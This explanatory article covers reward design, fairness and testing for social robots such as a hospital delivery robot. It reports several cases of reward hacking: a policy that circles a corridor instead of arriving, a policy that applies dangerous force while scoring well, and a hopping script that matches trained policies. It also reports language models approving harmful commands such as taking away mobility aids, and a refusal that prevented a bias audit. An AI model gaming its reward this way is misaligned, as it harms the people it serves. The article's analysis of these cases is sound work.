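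These results describe choices that models made in text. Azeem and colleagues put the personal details into the prompt themselves, and they did not train a reward or run a robot. Newer models have long since replaced both models in the table. The journal version, which lists Hundt as first author, appeared in 2025 in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*. It also covered a model from Meta, according to TechCentral.ie's *Scientists warn robots exhibit discrimination and safety risks in everyday use*.

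King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) reports that the models in the study also overwhelmingly approved a harmful command: to take a mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane, away from its user. People who rely on these aids compare having one taken away to having a leg broken. A tidying robot whose reward treats every object alike would earn the same point for putting away a cane as an umbrella, and only people who need canes would be harmed.

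### Tests of newer models

Yoldas and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models, with cars instead of service robots. They started with 3,157 written descriptions of real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They added a personal characteristic to each description and asked the model whether the car should stop. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference in the answers came from the added words.

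Qwen-3, a model with 8 billion parameters, stopped for 92 per cent of pedestrians when the description left out gender, but for only 61 per cent of women and 10 per cent of paralysed people. The low rate for paralysed people may have arisen because the description seemed to contradict the scene, which showed somebody about to step into the road, but driving on for that reason is no safer. Llama-3.1 stopped almost every time, though its rate for paralysed people was 95 per cent. GPT-4o also nearly always stopped. Its rates for different religions differed by about half a percentage point, which is statistically significant with thousands of scenes but small in practice.

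Models that process photographs were harder to test, because no two photographs differ only in the pedestrian. Yoldas and colleagues used images that the model itself had classified as showing a pedestrian who wanted to cross and a situation where the car had to stop. They then asked it separately whether to stop and what the pedestrian's characteristics were. Qwen-2.5-VL chose to stop for 7 per cent of people it classified as fair-skinned and for none it classified as dark-skinned. Qwen-3-VL chose to stop for 35 per cent of women and 28 per cent of men.

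This is weaker evidence than the text test, because a dim photograph could make a model both classify someone's skin as darker and miss the need to stop. The low rates are alarming in themselves, since these models mostly drove on after judging that the car had to stop. GPT-4o refused to answer questions about personal characteristics, so the researchers had to leave it out, which shows that a safeguard against profiling people can also prevent an audit for bias.

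Personal details can enter a prompt by accident. When Yoldas and colleagues had a model describe the original street images, it mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times in 3,346 descriptions, although nobody had asked it to. A robot that passes camera descriptions to a language model could therefore base decisions on gender without its designers planning it.

Route choices may also be affected. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) gave a vision-language model several paths through a mapped building and a description of a person, and reports that the model's choices were biased. But the two people described, Tom, who is 25 and Asian, and Mary, who is 55 and American, differ in sex, age and origin, so comparing them can't show which of these mattered.

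None of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026. Zhu and colleagues used current models such as GPT-6 Astra to plan a robot arm's movements, but they measured physical harm, not differences between groups. GPT-4o's small gaps suggest that stronger models may treat people more equally in plain text questions. That is a reason to repeat the tests, especially with camera images, before using such a model to control a robot's behaviour on a ward.

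### When different treatment is justified

Treating everyone identically can also be unfair, as when a robot gives everybody five seconds to clear a narrow stretch. Londoño and colleagues consider different outputs unfair when there is no valid reason for them, so judging fairness requires deciding which reasons are valid.

Giving wheelchair users more room is easy to justify. In the 2.4 m corridor described earlier, a robot 60 cm wide can leave a gap of at most 25 cm beside a 70 cm wide wheelchair in the middle. If the robot drifts, a person on foot can step aside, but a wheelchair can't move sideways. The extra room is needed because of the chair's width and the way it moves, which the robot can measure without knowing anything about the user's health. This different treatment also benefits the wheelchair user, but it can become a disadvantage. If the robot waits whenever a wheelchair is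 in the corridor, deliveries to a ward with many wheelchair users take longer, and a reward for finished deliveries then favours the other wards.

There is a good reason not to ask someone with an injured back to help with the heavy box, but no good reason to pass over a deaf person. The models' rescue priorities are harder to judge. Azeem and colleagues regard low priority for white and able-bodied people as mostly positive, because disasters tend to hit excluded groups harder. That is a reasonable basis for deciding which district to prepare first, but a poor one for choosing between two people trapped in the same building, where injuries and rising water matter far more.

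A sensible idea most easily becomes stereotyping when a robot chooses its distance from people based on their assumed culture. Azeem and colleagues cite a robot designed to do this. People from different places may well differ on average in the distance they prefer, but an average describes individuals badly, and researchers in this area have also tended to confuse culture with nationality.

Suppose people from one country like a robot to stand 90 cm away on average, people from another like 110 cm, and individuals in both countries typically differ from their country's average by 30 cm. If one person is picked at random from each country, the person from the second country will want the smaller distance about a third of the time. A robot that stands 100 cm from everyone is typically off by 32 cm. Using each country's average reduces this error only to 30 cm, or to 31 cm if the robot guesses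 the country wrong one time in five.

To gain that centimetre or two, the robot has to infer where people come from by how they look or speak. Keeping one's distance from members of a group is also a common form of discrimination. Someone who sees the robot stand closer to everybody else may take the extra 20 cm as an insult, even if the robot is at the distance they prefer.

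## Reducing unequal treatment

Once designers decide that a difference in treatment is unjustified, they can change the reward, retrain the robot when the difference appears in its records, hide personal details from it, or let people on site choose an openly stated rule. Changing the reward requires designers to decide what equal treatment means.

### What counts as an equal share

The ward robot described earlier finishes 12 requests an hour if it serves only patients who make quick requests, 9 if it gives both groups equal time, and 8 if it serves equal numbers from each. An obvious remedy is a fairness term that subtracts points for unequal service:

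hourly reward = finished requests − w × (difference between the groups' finished requests)

Serving only the quick group earns a reward of 12 − 12w, splitting time equally earns 9 − 3w, and serving equal numbers earns 8. The robot still ignores the slow group if w is below one third, and serves four patients from each group if w is above one third. Tuning w never makes equal time the single best policy.

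Setting a minimum share of time for a group gives finer control. If slow patients must get at least a third of the robot's time, it finishes eight quick requests and two slow ones. Multiplying the two groups' totals of finished requests, instead of adding them, also gives slow patients more time. Splitting time equally finishes six quick requests and three slow ones, which scores 6 × 3 = 18, while finishing four of each scores only 4 × 4 = 16.

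A robot's reward function can be written to produce either split, but the mathematics doesn't determine which is better. Moving from equal time to equal numbers of finished requests gives the slow group one more finished request an hour and the quick group two fewer. That may be right if the slow group is asking for water and the quick group for newspapers. The choice also depends on whether the hospital compares groups or individual patients, since the table assumes that eight patients make quick requests and four make slow ones.

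| Rule | Requests per hour | Per quick patient | Per slow patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 12 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Equal time for each patient | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Equal time for each group | 9 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Equal numbers from each group | 8 | 0.5 | 1 |

On this ward, if the robot spends equal time on each group, every patient gets the same number of requests finished. If it finishes equal numbers of requests from each group, slow patients each get twice as many finished as the others. All three fairness rules sound reasonable, but each favours different people.

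The loss in output may also shrink. If practice cut the time for a slow request from 10 minutes to 7, a robot that gave each group equal time would complete 10.3 requests an hour instead of 9.

### How people respond to a robot's shares

Claure, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, tested guaranteeing each teammate a minimum share of turns. They paired people online to play Tetris, and a program chose which player would control the next seven pieces. The program favoured the player with the better record but also tried the other when it had little evidence about who was better. With a 25 per cent minimum added, each player gets one fixed turn in every block of four, and the program assigns the other two.

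They analysed 282 players, each assigned to a minimum of 25, 33 or 50 per cent. Weaker players trusted the program more at 33 per cent than at 25. Neither the team's score nor the players' ratings of fairness differed significantly between the three minimums, though median scores rose with the minimum, possibly because weaker players put in less effort when they got fewer turns. On the ward, raising the slow patients' minimum from 25 to 33 per cent of the robot's time would mean it completed half a request fewer per hour. But patients waiting for a drink may react differently from people playing a game.

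People reacted more strongly in an experiment with physical robots. *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (Claure, Candon and colleagues, 2024) describes how 40 people played Space Invaders against one robot while a second robot helped one side or the other. When the second robot helped both sides equally, people rated its fairness at 3.48 out of 5. When it spent half the game helping only one side, the rating fell to about 1.6, and people also trusted it less on moral grounds. Those who had received the extra help rated it only slightly fairer than those who had lost out did, and that difference could be due to chance. When the favouritism came first, a minute of equal help did not clearly restore the ratings.

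However, the equal game always came first, so some of the drop could come from boredom or the contrast with what people had just seen. The rival for help was also a robot, and people may mind more, or less, when another person gets the help.

A fairness formula can also miss what people consider fair. In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (Chang, Baraka and colleagues, 2025), a simulated robot assigned cookie-decorating jobs to a participant and a simulated teammate whom the participant believed to be human. The first fairness reward was based on how equally the jobs suited each teammate's skills and preferences, not on output. Teams finished an average of 19.2 cookies under this reward, compared with 24.6 under a reward for efficiency alone. Participants rated its overall fairness at 3.3 out of 7, although the formula had predicted a 7. The most capable participants resented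 getting fewer of the jobs they did best.

The second version gave efficiency a weight of 0.7 and fairness 0.3. It used the psychologist J. Stacy Adams's definition of fairness, in which everyone gets the same return for what they put in. Here the return was work the person liked, and the input was their skill. Output fell only from 16.3 to 14.5 cookies, and participants thought the robot took preferences into account more fairly. Their ratings of overall fairness hardly differed, at 5.0 and 4.9. The two studies had six and seven participants, so they are more useful as a warning about the first formula than as support for the second. Adams's definition also suits colleagues better than patients, because a hospital robot that followed it would give less help to patients who can do less.

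A badly chosen fairness rule can make everyone worse off. *Fair navigation planning* (2020) describes a humanitarian robot whose route determines which people it finds. No route let the robot find every group at exactly the same rate, and some stricter definitions of fairness left every group worse off than the ordinary goal of equal rates. Correcting for one characteristic could also introduce a bias in another, so routes adjusted for health and age might turn out to favour rich neighbourhoods.

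### Monitoring decisions and relearning

A fairness term covers only the groups and harms that the designer thought of. Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021), in *From Learning to Relearning*, proposed a way to catch others after the robot has started work. In the *learning* stage, the robot imitates people under added constraints, such as keeping to the right. In the *relearning* stage, it does the following:

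1. It records its decisions, including its speed, its distance from people and any rules it broke.
2. A program sorts the records into clusters of similar behaviour.
3. The program measures how strongly each cluster is linked to characteristics such as age, sex or disability.
4. If a link exceeds a threshold, the robot loses reward and adjusts its policy.

For example, a hospital robot might record 1,000 passes by people, with 200 fast, close passes forming a cluster. If people with walking frames account for 10 per cent of all passes but 30 per cent of that cluster, the link could trigger the penalty.

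Hurtado and colleagues illustrate the need for this with an existing navigation model that takes a person's gender as an input and never allows the robot to come near women. A guide robot that used it would stay further from women than from men and might lose them on the way. The designers can remove that input, but bias learned from recordings is harder to find, and the clusters should help them find it.

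The program can't tell whether a link between a person's traits and the robot's behavior is justified. It would flag a robot that slows down near older people as well as one that avoids people of a certain race, so someone has to decide which differences to correct. The penalty is also imprecise, because the link emerges over hundreds of passes while the robot receives its reward one step at a time. The robot may lose points during a considerate pass.

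Hurtado and colleagues worked through three imagined scenarios but did not run the framework on a robot. In a follow-up paper, *Doing Right by Not Doing Wrong in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Londoño, Röfer and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that a human supervisor still has to tell the robot which characteristics its policy treats unfairly. They suggest that people tell a robot directly when it behaves badly, since unfairness is easier to recognise than perfect fairness.

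In *Fairness-Sensitive Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Reducing Bias in Robotic Assistance*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested a similar loop on a simulated restaurant robot. They compared how often the robot ignored people from different groups, answered them late or from an unsuitable distance, or came within half a metre of them. When a detector based on the judgements of 24 volunteers classified the behaviour as biased, the system halved the robot's reward.

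Zhu and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, and the average difference between groups fell with both, from 0.104 to 0.082 and from 0.093 to 0.066. But with the first algorithm, the difference in how often the robot came dangerously close nearly doubled, from 0.079 to 0.147. They had suggested giving this risk the heaviest penalty, yet they weighted all four problems equally in the test.

These scores also measure only differences in treatment, so a robot that came within half a metre of everybody would have a perfect score for risk. A penalty for unequal treatment therefore needs a separate limit on how badly the robot may treat anyone.

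### Hiding who people are

Designers can keep personal details from influencing the robot's decisions instead of correcting those decisions. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (Liu and colleagues, January 2026) does this by adding noise. In the main test, a vision-language model chose whether Mary or Tom, the two personnel staff described earlier, should receive a confidential document about maternity, holiday or sick leave. Their offices were equally far away. In 100 runs, three OpenAI models consistently chose Mary.

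The choice gave Mary more work. Since the two people differ in sex, age and origin, a better baseline would change one detail at a time. Mary was also always listed second, but the order is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the choices became more even when the researchers scrambled the personal details and kept the order the same.

The paper measures unfairness as a ratio:

unfairness = ln(largest expected burden / smallest expected burden)

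If Mary gets 80 documents and Tom gets 20, the unfairness is ln 4 = 1.39, and if each gets 50, it is 0. The strict version applies to each kind of document separately. If Mary got all the documents about maternity leave and Tom got the same number about sick leave, the overall workload would be fair but the strict measure would be infinite.

To add noise, a program reports each personal detail truthfully with probability p and otherwise substitutes the other person's. This is a form of *differential privacy*, which limits how much an output can reveal about a person. Its strength is

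ε = ln(p / (1 − p))

A smaller ε means more privacy. The paper proves that unfairness can't exceed ε if the burden doesn't depend on who carries it and the model's other information is unrelated to the hidden details. If the program reports names truthfully 70 per cent of the time, ε is 0.85, and neither person can get more than 2.3 times as many documents as the other.

The test scrambled name, age and origin separately, and the limits for separate details add together. The table shows the largest possible ratio of Mary's documents to Tom's.

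| Chance that each detail is true | ε for one detail | Limit with one detail | Limit with three details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 2.3 | 12.7 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 9 | 729 |

For instance, a model might always pick the person who looks more like Mary on paper, and choose at random when they look equally like her. If it saw only a name, which is right 70 per cent of the time, Mary would get 70 of 100 documents. With all three details, she would get 84, because the details together reveal more than any one alone.

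In the experiment, more noise led to a more even workload with all three models. The researchers took 50 samples at each noise level, so the measurements are rough. A fair coin flipped 50 times often gives a split as uneven as 30 to 20.

The condition about other information is the weakest part of the guarantee. If most night staff come from one country, a model given the rota can largely infer where someone comes from, however much noise the program adds to their stated origin. Adding noise to the rota as well may not help. In an example constructed in the paper, scrambling other information changed two groups' average outcomes from equal to a ratio of four to one.

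Noise is also unsuitable for details the robot needs. If, 30 per cent of the time, a program described a wheelchair user as walking, the robot would then leave too little room. It is simpler to omit from the prompt any details that should make no difference, such as a clerk's age. This protects people as well as the strongest noise does, and nobody has to pick a value of p.

### Choosing the rule in the open

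Even people who aren't prejudiced can disagree about whom a robot should help first. *Designing for Disagreement* (Ng, 2026) proposes that an institution approve a short list of priority rules and let authorised staff choose among them. In the paper's example, a guide robot in a busy station can help only one person at a time. The rules might include helping people with urgent needs first, going by order of arrival, or giving priority to vulnerable people.

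At the start of a shift, staff choose a rule for whom the robot helps first. When the robot leaves a tourist waiting to help someone who has lost a wallet, it tells the tourist that urgent needs come first and that it will return. The tourist can object and ask for a member of staff, but can't change the rule. The robot records the rule, the delay and any objection for later review.

On the ward, this would make the choice between equal time and equal numbers visible. At present, that choice might be set by a weight in the reward function that only an engineer has seen. However, Ng has not tested the idea with people, and it depends on the institution writing a good list.

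One objection is that local choice can entrench local prejudice. Ng's list excludes openly discriminatory rules, but a neutral-sounding rule can have the same effect. Staff who find slow patients tiresome could choose "shortest request first". That rule is efficient and easy to explain, but it gives those patients nothing while the queue is full. A minimum share that applies under every rule would prevent this. So would giving patients a say in the list, since the staff who choose the rule don't have to wait for the robot.

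User objections are an unreliable safeguard because some people are less able to object, as Ng acknowledges. If the robot passes over 20 quick patients and 60 slow ones in a week, and 30 per cent of the quick patients object but only 5 per cent of the slow ones do, the record will contain six objections from quick patients and three from slow ones. A manager who counted objections would wrongly conclude that the robot passed over quick patients more often.

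### Auditing without exposing people

A better check is to compare how the robot treats each group, but that requires knowing which group each person belongs to. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), which proposes design principles for humanoids, calls such comparisons essential "where appropriate and lawful". Withholding this information from the robot protects people's privacy and can reduce bias, but if nobody else has it either, an auditor can't tell whether withholding it reduced bias.

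The hospital can ease the conflict by keeping the robot's data separate from the auditor's. The robot would record only room numbers and waiting times. An auditor would hold the personal details of patients who agreed to share them, match them to the robot's records and publish only group averages. Patients would have to trust the auditor, and those who decline to share their details might be the ones the robot treats worst.

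Adding noise to the group labels could also protect patients from the auditor, but it makes differences between groups look smaller. If two groups are equally large and 70 per cent of the labels are true, a real difference of 10 percentage points appears as 4. The effect is much stronger when one group is small. If 50 of 1,000 encounters involved wheelchair users, the program would label 35 of those correctly, but it would also label 285 of the other 950 as involving wheelchair users. The 10-point difference would appear as less than one point.

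Small groups are difficult to audit even with accurate labels. To have a good chance of detecting that a robot ignores 20 per cent of requests from one group and 10 per cent from another, an auditor needs about 200 requests from each. If wheelchair users make two requests a day between them, collecting 200 takes more than three months. Collisions are rarer still, and fifty passes without one are compatible with a true collision rate of almost 6 per cent. When a ward has a single wheelchair user, the group average is that person's record, so publishing it reveals how the robot treated them.

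Londoño, Röfer and colleagues add that there may be no sample of users to compare when robots learn new tasks from individuals, as when two people each teach their own robot to fold laundry.

Some protections need no group data. To protect the slow patients, the hospital could require the robot to answer every request within 30 minutes, which anyone could check from the room numbers and times. But if patients make 80 minutes' worth of requests every hour, as in the earlier example, the robot can't meet the limit whatever its reward function, and the hospital needs a second robot or another porter.

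## Testing and revising a reward

The easiest way to test a reward is with simple arithmetic, which designers can do before any training. For example, if a ward's requests take 80 minutes of work each hour, one robot cannot handle them all. Later stages of testing take more work and reveal different faults.

| Stage | Faults it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation on paper | Absurd trade-offs, such as ten points for standing still | Behaviour that nobody thought to calculate |
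| Simulation | Common faults over thousands of trips, and the effect of changing one weight | How real people move and feel |
| Staged trials with people | Discomfort, confusion, and differences between two versions | Rare events, and habits that take months to form |
| Deployment | Rare events, and people and places that nobody planned for | Causes, because many things change at once |

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) recommends turning problems from deployments into standard scenarios that researchers can repeat in a laboratory. Later versions of the reward then have to pass the same scenarios, so a revision that fixes one fault is less likely to bring back another.

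### Tuning by trial and error

For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), researchers asked teams that had trained self-driving cars how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams that described their process had picked some terms, trained a policy, and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied with the driving.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth and colleagues (2023) used computer experiments and observations of experts at work to study the effects of designing rewards by trial and error. In both, rewards became *overfitted*, meaning they suited the learning algorithm and settings used during tuning but not others.

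In the corridor example, the discount factor changes how long the delivery robot waits for the nurse at the trolley, even though the reward table stays the same. Without discounting, the robot waits up to 72 steps before squeezing past becomes the better choice. If the discount factor is 0.99 and the ward is 10 m beyond the nurse, it waits only about 6 steps, because waiting delays all the later reward for progress and arrival. Yet only one of the ten papers examined in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* fully reported its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a trip.

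Booth and colleagues also found that experts tend to judge each situation on its own, whereas the learning algorithm adds up the rewards. Suppose an engineer gives the robot 10 points for arriving, subtracts 0.5 for each step beside a nurse and adds 0.1 for each step in a clear corridor. A delivery that takes 100 steps along a clear corridor earns 20 points, but driving up and down the same corridor for 500 steps without arriving earns 50.

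Language models can now do much of the trial and error in reward design, as in *Eureka*. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six automated methods under equal conditions and tested 30 design choices. Only four clearly helped, including giving the language model a summary of the training results and keeping the version of the policy that earned the most reward during training. Further rounds of revision helped less and less, probably because they mostly adjusted the reward's weights.

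Automation speeds up the search, but designers can still end up improving the wrong score. In the assistive simulator of Hinckeldey and colleagues, one policy scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 N, about the weight of 300 kg. It did badly only on a separate score for the patient's preferences. In a humanoid task meant to reward walking or crawling, a script that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well as the best trained policies.

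Designers can catch some errors before training by comparing the reward with people's judgements. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's. For example, a nurse who ranks five recorded trips has compared ten pairs. If the reward reverses four of those pairs, its weights need revising. The measure can mislead if the rankings don't reflect what the nurse wants.

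### Why good scores can mislead

An evaluation is *circular* if it measures a quantity that is in the reward. Soualhi and colleagues' proxemic reward penalised crowding, and their robots kept further from people. This shows that the training worked, but only a measure from outside the reward can show whether people felt better.

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), fourteen robotics experts designed rewards for simulated driving, and the researchers counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. The researchers left these criteria out of the features the experts used to build their rewards. The counts become a less independent check if designers see them and retune until they fall, so it helps to keep some test scenarios hidden until the end.

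Social measures can also mislead if researchers compute them only for successful trips, as Soualhi and colleagues did for clearance. Suppose two robots each make 80 trips through wide corridors, passing people at 80 cm, and 20 trips through narrow ones. Robot A hits somebody on every narrow trip, while robot B passes people at 30 cm. Over successful trips alone, A's average clearance is 80 cm and B's is 70 cm, so A looks more considerate. Counting each collision as a clearance of zero lowers A's average to 64 cm.

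Simulated pedestrians are another source of error. Most follow a fixed rule, often one that makes them help avoid collisions, so a robot can learn to rely on people to move out of its way. Shen and colleagues found in tests that collisions rise quickly when fewer people move aside.

Realism is hard to measure, though making simulated pedestrians more realistic seems the obvious remedy. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, built eight models of human drivers and six of people handing over an object. They scored how closely each model resembled recordings of people, then used the model to train a robot. One score compares the model's overall mix of speeds, accelerations and gaps with that in the recordings, and a score of 0 means a perfect match.

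| Model of a human driver | Mismatch with recordings | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules (Gipps) | 0.23 | 0% |
| Hand-written rules (IDM) | 0.31 | 0.06% |
| Simple neural network trained on recordings | 0.03 | 63% |
| Random acceleration | 0.05 | 91% |

A model can produce the right mix of speeds and gaps and still drive into other cars. None of the scores consistently predicted which model would be best for training the robot. Even training the robot with exactly the kind of people it would meet in the test was not always best.

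Jiang and colleagues tested each robot against every human model, not just the one it had trained with, and fitted the test models to separate recordings. Neither task involved pedestrians, but the same method would also suit robots in corridors. Tests of a delivery robot should include simulated people who step aside, people who ignore it and people who stop without warning.

### Asking people who meet the robot

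In two experiments from 2026, people reported how comfortable they felt near a moving robot. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) describes the first, in which 22 men and 10 women aged 23 to 41 walked towards a robot in a hallway 3.2 m wide. The robot moved at 1.4 m/s for half of them and 2.8 m/s for the rest. An operator steered it by remote control, but the participants believed it drove itself. Each person passed it five times and rated their comfort from 1 to 5.

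The average rating was 4.04 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher one. Comfort was most strongly linked to the shortest *time to collision*, the distance between the robot and the person divided by the speed at which they approach each other. If they are 2 m apart and closing at 2.8 m/s, the time to collision is 0.7 seconds. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1, the strength of this link was 0.27, compared with 0.22 for the closest distance and 0.21 for speed. Comfort rose sharply as the closest distance passed about half a metre, then levelled off.

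Jafari and colleagues then built a predictor that gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of six measurements and predicts comfort when the total is 4 or more. It was right in 96 of 145 encounters (66 per cent). But people had rated 95 of the 145 encounters as comfortable (a 4 or 5), so always predicting comfort would have been right only one time fewer. A rule based only on keeping 1 m away was right in 57 per cent of encounters.

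People were uncomfortable in 22 per cent of the encounters the predictor classed as comfortable and 51 per cent of the others, so it is useful as a warning sign but risky as a reward. It missed 18 of the 50 uncomfortable encounters, and a robot trained on it could learn to produce more of the kind it misses. It may also do worse with new people, because the researchers chose the points using the same data they tested it on. Most participants already knew mobile robots, and all were much younger than many hospital patients.

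The second experiment (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, 2026) apparently used the same 32 people, and added two robots that actually drove themselves. One reacted to distance and the other to time to collision. Both were tuned in simulation to maximise the sum of a speed score and a comfort score based on time to collision. A robot could also reach a high sum by driving straight ahead at top speed and leaving the pedestrian to get out of the way, so the researchers required a minimum for each score.

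The result shows why circular evaluation matters. Among the 16 people who met both robots, the time-based robot's shortest time to collision averaged 0.94 seconds, compared with 0.71 for the robot that an operator steered at 1.4 m/s. Yet people found the human-steered robot more comfortable, by a margin that was only just significant. They also rated it smoother, a quality that neither score measured. Tuning time to collision was still useful, because people preferred the time-based robot to the distance-based one.

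In *Overlapping Social Navigation Principles*, Ikeda, Higger and colleagues studied which qualities of a robot's behavior matter most to observers. They showed 166 people online four videos of a four-legged robot meeting someone in a hallway 1.5 m wide. In the first, the robot kept to the right, walked at 0.5 m/s and pointed its arm where it was going. Each of the other videos changed one thing: the robot walked down the middle, moved at 1.3 m/s or didn't point.

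People ranked the complete version best and the robot in the middle worst, with no clear difference between the other two. They felt less safe with the robot in the middle than with the fast one. Making the robot keep right might therefore do more to help people feel safe than slowing it down. But in such a narrow hallway, keeping right also gives the other person more room, so the results don't show whether people were responding to the social norm or the extra distance. Participants had also just watched a video of people walking on the right, which may have made them more aware of the norm.

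Videos are a poor way to test a reward when they can't show the danger. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers judged from video whether robots had completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 for simple arm tasks but only 0.36 for assistive tasks, where success depends on things like contact force.

### Guidelines for a fair test

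Francis and colleagues drew up the eight principles that Kabir and Mysorewala reproduce, and added guidelines for testing them. They recommend first using standard measurements in simulation to weed out bad policies. The measurements include success, collisions sorted by what the robot hit, time-outs, time spent stalled, path length, the closest distance to a person and the shortest time to collision. Once the robot is reliable, they recommend using surveys with validated questions to find out how people experience it.

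Researchers should state the threshold used for each figure, because a robot that stays out of a 50 cm zone for 95 per cent of a trip may stay out of a 1.2 m zone for much less of it. They should also report the spread of results, since an average closest distance of 80 cm can include a pass at 5 cm. For trials with people, the guidelines call for informed consent, a clear research question that justifies the risk, and either a safety layer or someone ready to stop the robot.

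To make tests repeatable, Francis and colleagues propose a *scenario card*, which describes the space, the robot's task, what the person is meant to do, and what counts as success or failure. On the card for a head-on meeting, the ideal outcome is that the robot goes around the person. But the scenario's definition leaves open who moves aside, so that researchers don't discard encounters in which people behave unexpectedly.

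Existing benchmarks fell well short of these guidelines. Of the nine that Francis and colleagues reviewed, only one clearly based its evaluation on human data, and none had finished validating its survey questions. The guidelines set no pass marks, because a good result depends on the context. A robot delivering post should give way more readily than one rushing an emergency drug to a doctor, even in the same corridor. Each hospital therefore has to set its own pass marks.

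### After the robot starts work

An incident log should count encounters as well as incidents. Ten complaints in 500 encounters is a worse result than 15 in 3,000. The log should also record near misses and every time somebody stopped or pushed the robot, because collisions are too rare to reveal most faults.

A *reward report* is a running document that records each change to the reward, the reason for it and the expected effect. An entry for the delivery robot might look like this.

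| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Discomfort distance raised from 25 to 45 cm |
| Reason | Six patients complained of close passes |
| Kept the same | Discount factor, time step, learning algorithm, simulated pedestrians |
| Expected side effect | Up to 20 seconds more waiting per trip |
| Check | Complaints and waiting times for each group after four weeks |
| Reverse if | Any group waits twice as long for deliveries |

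Without this record, an engineer who notices slow deliveries a year later might lower the distance to 25 cm again, unaware of the complaints.

A log can also omit harm outside the places it covers. Suppose the revised robot avoids the busy main corridor and takes a quiet one past a ward where patients are sleeping. The number of close passes falls, but the robot's rattling wheels now wake patients it never detects. To learn about this, the hospital would have to ask every ward along the route, including those that receive no deliveries.

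People can hide a robot's fault by adapting to it. Francis and colleagues report several cases in which robots with a good record around their developers later hit visitors. A review concluded that the developers had probably learned to keep out of the robot's way without realising it.

The same thing can happen on a ward. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 people the robot meets are staff and 100 are visitors, and that it brushes against 1 per cent of staff and 2 per cent of visitors, making 11 contacts in all. Six months later, staff have learned to press themselves against the wall, and their rate has fallen to 0.1 per cent. The total drops to about 3, although the robot hasn't changed and visitors are in as much danger as before. Recording who gave way in each encounter, as Goyal and colleagues did in their hallway, would show that the drop came from staff getting out of the way.

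Experienced staff may also judge the robot too kindly. Participants at the symposium that led to the guidelines reported that newcomers forgave a robot's errors less readily than robotics researchers did, and that the people who ran the robots every day forgave the most. A survey after deployment should therefore include people who have just met the robot.

### A test plan for the delivery robot

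The hospital could test the delivery robot as follows, using Shen and colleagues' reward table as the first draft. The numbers are examples. The hospital should set its own numbers before testing starts, so that nobody can choose pass marks to fit the results.

1. **Paper check.** Calculate how long the robot will wait for the nurse at the trolley, what collision risk it will accept and what it earns by standing still, all at the discount factor that training will use. Ask ten patients, visitors and staff to rank five recorded trips, and compare their rankings with the reward's.
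2. **Simulation.** Train policies with two learning algorithms and five random seeds each. Test every policy on 1,000 trips among people who step aside, 1,000 among people who ignore the robot and 1,000 among people who stop or sway without warning. Include walking frames and wheelchairs, and count failed trips in every average. Keep two scenarios hidden from the designers until the end, such as a stretcher coming the other way.
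3. **Staged trials.** In a closed corridor, with the safety controller running and a person holding a stop button, recruit 20 people from each group in the table below. Each person meets the new robot, the previous version and a robot steered by an operator, in random order. Ask about comfort and smoothness, and whether they could tell which side the robot would take.
4. **Limited deployment.** Run the robot on one ward for three months, starting at 1 m/s. Keep the incident log, and have an observer record who gives way on one day a week.
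5. **Revision.** Change one thing at a time, enter it in the reward report, and repeat the earlier steps, including every scenario that came from an incident.

Suppose the hospital decides that at most 20 per cent of people should have to stop or step aside for the robot. The first 1,000 observed encounters might produce these results.

| Group | Encounters | Had to stop or step aside | Felt uncomfortable |
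|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 700 | 10% | 8% |
| Visitors and patients walking unaided | 220 | 25% | 20% |
| People with walking frames | 50 | 40% | 40% |
| Wheelchair users | 30 | 50% | 40% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 16% | 13% |

The robot meets the limit overall, but only because most encounters are with staff. If the hospital applies the limit to each group, the robot exceeds it for the other three. The estimate for wheelchair users is based on only 30 encounters, so the true share could be between about a third and two thirds, but even a third is well over the limit.

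Contacts are too rare for a table like this. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the robot touches fewer than one person in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 encounters without a contact. At 200 encounters a day, that takes 15 days across all groups. Only six encounters a day involve wheelchair users, so the same evidence for them would take 500 days. The safety controller therefore has to protect them from contact, and engineers can test it with an empty wheelchair before any patient meets the robot.
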